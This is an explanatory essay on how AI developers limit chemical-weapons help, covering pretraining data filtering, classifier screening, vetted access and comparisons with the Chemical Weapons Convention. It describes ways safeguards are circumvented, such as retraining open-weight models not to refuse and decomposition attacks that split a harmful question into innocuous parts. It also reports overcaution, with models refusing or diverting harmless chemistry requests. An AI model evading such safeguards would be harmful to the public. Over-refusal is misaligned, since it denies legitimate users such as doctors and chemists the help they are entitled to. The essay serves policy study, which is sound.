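AI models learn from very large collections of text. Before training, a developer can use a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to find and remove documents that would help someone make a weapon. The finished model should know less about making weapons than one only trained to refuse. This matters because people have circumvented safeguards on AI models, and anyone can alter an open-weight model, which its developer lets the public download.

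*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained models from scratch without documents that a classifier had marked as relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced the models' advantage over random guessing on questions about such weapons by about a third. It had little effect on tests of ordinary abilities.

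O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found a more lasting effect in *Deep Ignorance*, which covered only biological threats. Their filtered models resisted relearning the subject when trained further on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about it. The researchers did not observe any loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use hazardous information included in a question. Filtering therefore protects less well when a model can search the web, as ChatGPT agent can, because the model may find the missing text there.

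Training data on chemistry may be harder to filter than data on virology. Texts on nerve agents overlap with those on pesticides, antidotes and industrial safety, and hydrogen cyanide appears in manuals for making plastics. A strict filter would remove some of this material, and the model might then give poor advice about a leak or a poisoned farm worker. Broad tests of scientific ability could miss such a loss because they include few questions on these topics. Anthropic says it filtered the training data for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with classifiers, among other methods, but does not report how this affected the models' knowledge of chemistry.

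### Screening questions and answers

Developers can also leave the knowledge in the model and check each conversation. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI first trained the model to refuse requests for weapons help and to avoid detailed, practical answers on dual-use topics. The model gave a safe response 88 per cent of the time on difficult prompts that specialists wrote to get round this training.

Two automated checks cover what the training misses. A fast classifier flags messages and answers about biology. A slower model then compares the flagged content with a set of categories to determine whether the user may see it. The categories distinguish weapons work, high-risk dual-use biology, and general explanations that would not let anyone carry out an experiment.

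In OpenAI's tests, the fast classifier caught 96 per cent of biological content. The slower model caught 84 per cent of dangerous content in a set of deliberately difficult examples, but 35 per cent of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI chose to catch more dangerous answers even though this meant blocking more harmless ones. These figures are for biology, and the categories do not fit chemistry well, because OpenAI defines high-risk dual-use work by its connection with agents that can reproduce.

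Most of the requests a screen flags in everyday use are probably harmless, because very few people want a weapon. Suppose that 100 out of a million chemistry conversations seek weapons help. A screen that catches 84 of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will stop 9,999 harmless conversations. Fewer than 1 per cent of the conversations it flags will be dangerous, even though it correctly passes 99 per cent of the harmless ones.

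Training a model to refuse harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless ones. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, refused 0.23 per cent of the harmless requests in one test, compared with 0.05 per cent for the company's Sonnet 4.5. Most of these refusals were on a few sensitive subjects, including chemical weapons, so people who work on protection against such weapons may be refused much more often than the average.

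Anthropic used to block a narrow range of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, it diverted "most requests related to biology and chemistry" to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it did this because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous biological research and because models had become better at real scientific work. It admitted that the safeguards were too broad and said it had accepted this to release the model sooner.

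Fable 5's screen hardly separates weapons help from ordinary chemistry, because it acts on the subject of a request more than on its danger. It could divert a student asking about reaction rates along with someone asking about nerve agents. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi's review of the system card, calls the range of biology questions affected "sometimes comically" broad.

Diverting a request to another model inconveniences the user less than refusing it. In Anthropic's own apps, users learn about the switch and still get an answer from a capable model. Software developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal unless they set up a fallback.

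Anthropic reports that Fable 5's classifiers together trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. This figure does not show how the classifiers affect chemists. If 1 per cent of sessions were about chemistry, the classifiers could divert all of them and still trigger in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions overall. A more useful measure would be the share of harmless chemistry requests that Fable 5 diverts to an older model, along with how much worse that model's answers are.

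Anthropic has not applied such broad screening to all its later models. According to its summaries, Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards that also limit its use for some biology research, while the less capable Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 have the narrower ones used for Opus 5. All three models count as CB-1. Anthropic bases the safeguards on how capable it thinks each model is of developing new weapons, so a model can get stricter screening even if it is below CB-2.

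### Giving vetted users fewer restrictions

A classifier processes only the text of a conversation, so it may be unable to distinguish a defence laboratory from a poisoner asking the same question. Developers can deal with this by checking who users are and giving approved users a less restricted version of the same model.

When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it was building a programme to give approved users detailed answers to dual-use questions for work in areas such as biodefence and the life sciences. It planned to consider each applicant's intended use and safety and security controls. The model would still block weapons help for approved users. Little is lost by this, because even trusted customers have little legitimate need for such help.

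Anthropic's programme removes more safeguards. According to Anthropic, it offers a small number of life-science researchers Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards, but keeps those against hacking. These researchers' requests are therefore not wrongly diverted, but the programme's safety depends much more on choosing them well.

Neither company's account of its plans includes results, such as how many people applied, how many the company rejected or whether anyone misused their access. Vetting is therefore the least measured of the three methods. It also favours large institutions, which can show that they have security procedures. A chemist at a small paint company might ask only harmless questions but, without a biomedical project, would not qualify for Anthropic's programme and would have to use the weaker model for most questions.

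Vetting also cannot stop someone from stealing the model. Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model's parameters.

Records of conversations can help a developer detect misuse by an approved user. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests, and then deletes it in almost all cases. Thirty days may be too short. OpenAI studied how someone might use a model to make a biological weapon and concluded that it would take weeks or months of persistent use, so Anthropic could delete the earliest requests before the later ones look suspicious.

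## Which parts of the schedule system carry over to general-purpose models

Under the Convention, whether a chemical is a weapon depends on its purpose. The schedules support this rule by relying on several facts about chemicals: a molecule has a fixed structure, the most dangerous ones have almost no civilian use, an unusually large stock suggests a prohibited purpose, and production takes place at sites that inspectors can visit. A similar system for general-purpose AI models would work only as far as models share these features.

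*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed studying how dual-use chemicals, among other technologies, are governed for lessons about AI. It also asked at what level to govern dual-use AI. The level matters because the counterpart of a scheduled chemical could be a whole model, one of its abilities or a single answer.

Suppose three people ask a model about nerve agent poisoning. One is an emergency doctor. Another is a chemist at a company that makes pesticides, some of which act on the same enzyme as nerve agents. The third wants to poison people.

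| Topic | Emergency doctor | Pesticide chemist | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising and treating poisoning | Main concern | Needed for worker safety | Possible opening question |
| How these chemicals affect the body | Useful | Main concern | Possible opening question |
| Making or spreading a nerve agent | No need | No need | Main concern |

### A molecule stays the same, but a model's abilities change

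Sarin has the same structure in every laboratory, so a chemist can compare it with the schedules once and the answer stays correct. A model's abilities, however, depend on how users phrase requests, which tools they connect and how anyone trains it later. The experiments on filtered training data gave direct evidence of this in biology: models trained without hazardous texts could still use the same information when a question included it. A model that gives an attacker no useful help at release might give a good deal a year later, after someone has retrained it or connected it to better tools.

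*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, 2026) points out that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of checking whether a substance is present. Under the Convention, states make that kind of judgement once, when they list a chemical, and inspectors then only have to identify the chemical. For models, someone would have to repeat the judgement with every release and every important new tool.

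Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. The 2019 additions to Schedule 1 took almost 20 months. If states amended a list of dangerous models at that pace, the list could fall three cycles behind.

Specialised programs look easier to list than general-purpose models. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, contrasts military AI of "defined and limited capability" with general models, whose full abilities nobody has seen yet. But in the 2022 drug-discovery experiment, researchers made even a specialised program look for poisons by changing its search criteria.

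Developers can partly compensate by testing a model with its safeguards off and with the tools that users will have. This resembles a family entry in the schedules, which covers variants of a chemical before anyone makes them. Developers still cannot test the model with tools that do not exist yet.

### Abilities with little legitimate use

The closest match to Schedule 1 is the ability to design a new chemical weapon. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposes that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Anthropic's CB-2 threshold also concerns new weapons.

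Even the ability to design toxic chemicals has some legitimate use. The OPCW working group on AI suggested using it to look for "blind spots" in the schedules. The Convention's rules for Schedule 1 chemicals let states make small amounts of nerve agents for protective work at approved facilities. A rule for AI could similarly let a few approved laboratories do defensive design work.

A request for a new chemical weapon has little legitimate use, but the skills needed to answer it have many. Drug companies predict toxicity to discard harmful compounds, and pesticide companies do it to protect farm workers. A rule against such requests would barely affect doctors and chemists, while a rule against the underlying skills would make the model much less useful to them.

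*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) distinguishes chemical weapons, which it says are not dual-use, from precursors and factories, many of which are. This is true by definition, because the treaty calls a chemical a weapon only when someone holds it for a prohibited purpose. But the same molecule, such as phosgene, can be held for permitted or prohibited purposes, and a general-purpose model is much more like phosgene than sarin.

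The Convention covers plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals because of what those plants might be able to make. Such a plant is a fairer counterpart than sarin, which has no civilian use, to a cluster of computer chips that can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast the cluster with sarin, and so exaggerate the difference between chemistry and AI.

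### What volume and pattern of use reveal

The schedules' quantity limits would not carry over well to a model's answers. Tonnes of sarin are suspicious because permitted uses consume very little of it, but information is not consumed when it is used. One good answer may be enough for an attacker, so a limit on questions could fail to stop one. It would also tend to flag legitimate users, such as a pesticide chemist who might ask hundreds of questions in an ordinary year.

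The Convention's condition on types of chemicals carries over to general-purpose models better than its condition on quantities. Questions about spreading a nerve agent don't fit an emergency doctor's work, just as some chemicals don't fit a company's business. The OPCW working group suggests some warning signs of this kind, such as requests that grow steadily riskier, or rapid work on new precursors without a clear commercial or research reason. Nobody yet knows how often chemists would be mistaken for attackers on the basis of these signs, so the case for using them rests on analogy and common sense.

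The "types and quantities" condition is not well defined even for chemicals. Twenty-six years after the treaty came into force, Dando (2023) urged states parties to set up a group to write guidelines on applying the condition in practice. AI developers who copied it would have to work out for themselves what it requires.

Computing power is the quantity in AI that most resembles tonnage. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of chips, which outsiders can count. Like the 200-tonne threshold for organic chemicals, a chip count indicates roughly what a site might be able to produce, but not how anyone will use the product.

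### Hosted models and downloadable ones

When a developer hosts a model, every user's questions pass through servers the company controls. The company can keep records, add safeguards quickly or withdraw the model. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an advocacy essay, says that the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos, which forced Anthropic to disable both. If so, the episode shows that a host keeps a lot of control after release, but also that this control can be indiscriminate, since a foreign doctor and a foreign chemist would have lost access along with any attacker.

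Nobody controls a downloadable model the way a developer controls a model it hosts. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own machine, retrain it not to refuse requests, and ask it anything without the developer knowing. A cylinder of chlorine can also travel far from its maker, but it eventually runs out, while people can use and copy a model file indefinitely. The premise that activity happens at a site therefore holds fairly well for hosted models but fails for downloaded ones. This follows from how each kind of model is run and doesn't depend on the comparison with chemicals.

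The training of a general-purpose model is easier to locate than its use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty that would move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into declared and monitored facilities. It cites as a precedent the 97 chemical weapons production facilities that states have declared under the Convention, most of which they have verifiably destroyed.

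Those were weapons plants, which states had to close. Data centres are more like the civilian plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, each of which inspectors visit only once every few decades on average. The precedent is therefore a stronger argument for requiring states to declare data centres than for monitoring them closely.

Monitoring chips could reveal a large undeclared training project. It could not distinguish the doctor's question from the attacker's.

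### Who can observe a user's purpose

The Convention's purpose rule carries over directly, because it already applies by law to people who use AI. Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* notes that any use of AI to develop or produce chemical weapons would in principle fall under Article I. A state that did this would violate the treaty, and an individual would break the national laws that Article VII requires. The model itself is not a chemical weapon, because it is not a toxic chemical, a munition, or equipment specifically designed for use with a munition.

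Applying the rule requires evidence of purpose, and no single party has all of it. The developer can read the conversation but cannot see the user. A hospital knows who its doctors are but not what they ask a model, and a chemical supplier knows only what its customers buy. The OPCW working group warns that monitoring purchases gives only a partial picture when a user combines AI planning tools with a remote laboratory.

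In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that many requests are harmful or harmless depending on who makes them and why. A safeguard that checks only the text has to rely on what users say about themselves, so an attacker can claim to be an emergency doctor. Verified credentials are harder to fake, but they prove identity or training, which is only indirect evidence of purpose, since a real pesticide chemist could still be planning a poisoning.

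Factory inspectors can't directly observe an owner's intentions, just as model developers can't observe a user's. But inspectors can weigh the factory's stock and compare it with invoices, while developers have nothing physical to check.

### The case for a narrow top tier and vetted access

The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) argues that governments could prohibit or regulate specific uses of AI, even though a ban on all military applications is probably infeasible. It is responding to sceptics who think AI will be exceptionally hard to control because it is a general-purpose technology from the civilian economy. Designing a new chemical weapon could be one of the uses that governments prohibit or regulate.

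A top tier for such requests would resemble Schedule 1, with strict rules for a small group of requests that hardly anyone needs to make. Schedule 1 puts little burden on industry, which suggests that this tier would also be a small burden, but that is an inference from chemistry. Developers' experience so far is less encouraging, because Fable 5's screen diverted most requests related to biology and chemistry. A classifier enforcing a narrow tier can therefore restrict many more requests than the tier is meant to cover.

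Wybitul proposes graded access for the topics below the top tier. A developer and outside experts would sort sensitive topics into categories by risk and choose a check for each. When the model produced an answer, a classifier would identify its category and the system would look up the user's credentials. The system could then release the answer, release it and keep extra records, or withhold it and show which check the user needed to pass. In Wybitul's biology example, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, an identity check unlocks some laboratory methods, and a biosafety certificate unlocks the most sensitive subjects. He puts the cost of an identity check at less than $2 per user.

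The OPCW working group discusses similar measures for companies that sell software for planning chemical synthesis. These companies could verify a user's identity and, where appropriate, employer and purpose. They could also filter out attempts to design prohibited chemicals and test their software for dangerous abilities before release.

The schedules list precursors as well as finished weapons, and Wybitul cites this as evidence that experts can divide a danger into components. This is fair evidence about chemicals but weaker evidence about knowledge, because a precursor is a separate substance that someone has to buy and store, while a reader can combine facts from many conversations.

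Vetted access also resembles the end-use certificate that an importing government signs for a Schedule 3 chemical. A hospital could similarly vouch for the doctor, and the pesticide company for its chemist. Both arrangements depend on the signer's honesty.

The argument for requiring credentials is strongest where models now refuse to answer. If a developer asks for credentials only in those cases, and the checks are strict enough to keep attackers out, legitimate users lose nothing and some get answers.

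Requiring credentials for questions that models now answer freely would place a greater burden on users. Wybitul estimates that a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect 0.85 per cent of queries, which he thinks developers would accept. But most of that burden would fall on people who work with pathogens, and the estimate does not cover chemistry. An emergency doctor with a poisoned patient cannot wait for a licence check, so questions about treatment would have to stay open to everyone, including attackers.

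### The case against separation

Chemical agents are harder to identify than an essay from the Hoover Institution suggests. The essay argues that they "could be clearly identified and banned", whereas AI is a collection of dual-use technologies, many of them from civilian industries. The nerve agent in Navalny's 2020 samples fitted no schedule entry, and chlorine is not listed at all. The essay is right, though, that nobody could ban general-purpose models the way states banned nerve agents. CNAS accepts this point in its reply that governments can regulate particular uses.

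A more specific objection is that the ability to help with weapons comes with general skill in chemistry. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge might consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs. For example, a pesticide chemist needs to understand these chemicals' effects on the body as much as an attacker does. Wybitul adds that developers struggle to remove knowledge from a trained model, because abilities are hard to define and hard to delete without side effects.

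Wybitul proposes that a developer first remove a sensitive subject from the model, then train a small separate module on it that switches on only when the subject comes up. The system would check the user's authorisation whenever the module switched on. An attacker who avoided the check by keeping the module off would also lose the knowledge stored in it. Wybitul says the method is entirely theoretical.

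The experiments on filtered training data are some evidence that developers can separate a subject from the rest of a model. However, the more lasting results come from biology, and chemistry may be harder to separate.

Critics can also object that any set of categories will miss variants. The OPCW working group says thousands of possible relatives of known agents may fall outside current controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises a similar problem with inspecting military factories, where inspectors might not recognise new weapons of mass destruction because nobody knows what form they would take.

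Requests also have variants. In what Wybitul calls a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful question into several ordinary ones that a screen would let through. The attacker in the example could ask about treatment and effects on the body for some time without standing out. Wybitul replies that a system could refuse all borderline questions by default, so an attacker would need real credentials instead of clever wording. But the borderline category would have to include a large part of ordinary chemistry to catch every fragment.

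Syria's chlorine attacks are good evidence that the general-purpose criterion can cover chemicals the schedules omit, but investigators there had a cylinder to analyse. When a hosted model gives a harmful answer, there is a log of it for as long as the developer keeps one, but an answer from a downloaded model may leave nothing that an investigator could find before the attack.

### Proposals modelled on the Convention

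Most proposals for AI borrow the OPCW's institutions more than its lists. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) compared the OPCW with four other international arrangements, covering nuclear security, biological weapons and export controls. They concluded that an AI agreement would need strong verification, technical experts who could keep up with change, and benefits that gave countries a reason to join.

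Wasil and colleagues' best evidence for verification comes from the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections. The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees while a party to the treaty, and Western intelligence agencies learned its scope from defectors. Wasil and colleagues also argue that the OPCW's power to carry out challenge inspections plays a crucial role in the organisation's effectiveness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that no such inspection has taken place, so the record gives this claim little support. The power may deter violations, but nobody can measure that effect.

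In *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (2024), Wasil examines how far the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, can serve as models. He argues that enforcement depends heavily on the major powers, as it did when Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. This difficulty could be greater for AI because the United States and China lead in the technology and both have a Security Council veto.

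Andersson Sundén and colleagues try to avoid this problem by proposing a new inspectorate, organised like the OPCW, that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another.

The proposal draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties. Treaties among many countries used international inspectors in 47.4 per cent of cases, compared with 4.9 per cent for treaties between two countries. These figures show what negotiators chose, not whether it worked. The proposal's automatic trigger has no counterpart in the Convention, and a government could still refuse to admit the inspectors.

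Staffing would also be difficult. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Other proposals would use the existing treaty. Kiyaei and Roul's *Statement on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) asked states parties to take proactive measures on AI threats. An article in *Modern Diplomacy* proposed extending the Convention to AI tools that design chemicals. The second proposal is unlikely to succeed, because the schedules list only chemicals and new duties on software would probably require an amendment to the main text, which a single negative vote can defeat.

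Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not*, proposes something closer to a declaration, in which companies would have to submit the results of their weapons-related tests to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. The OPCW has that expertise in chemistry but cannot compel a private company to show it anything, so national governments would have to require the submissions, as they already require declarations from chemical companies. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, likewise argue that independent auditors could check whether companies comply with limits on how they develop and release the most advanced AI.

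Sofi's proposal depends less on the analogy with chemicals than the others do. It does not require a fixed list of dangerous models or a way to determine users' intentions. Some of the test results already exist. For example, an outside body bound by confidentiality rules like the OPCW's could examine the unpublished scores from Anthropic's trial with chemists without revealing to potential attackers where the model is most useful.
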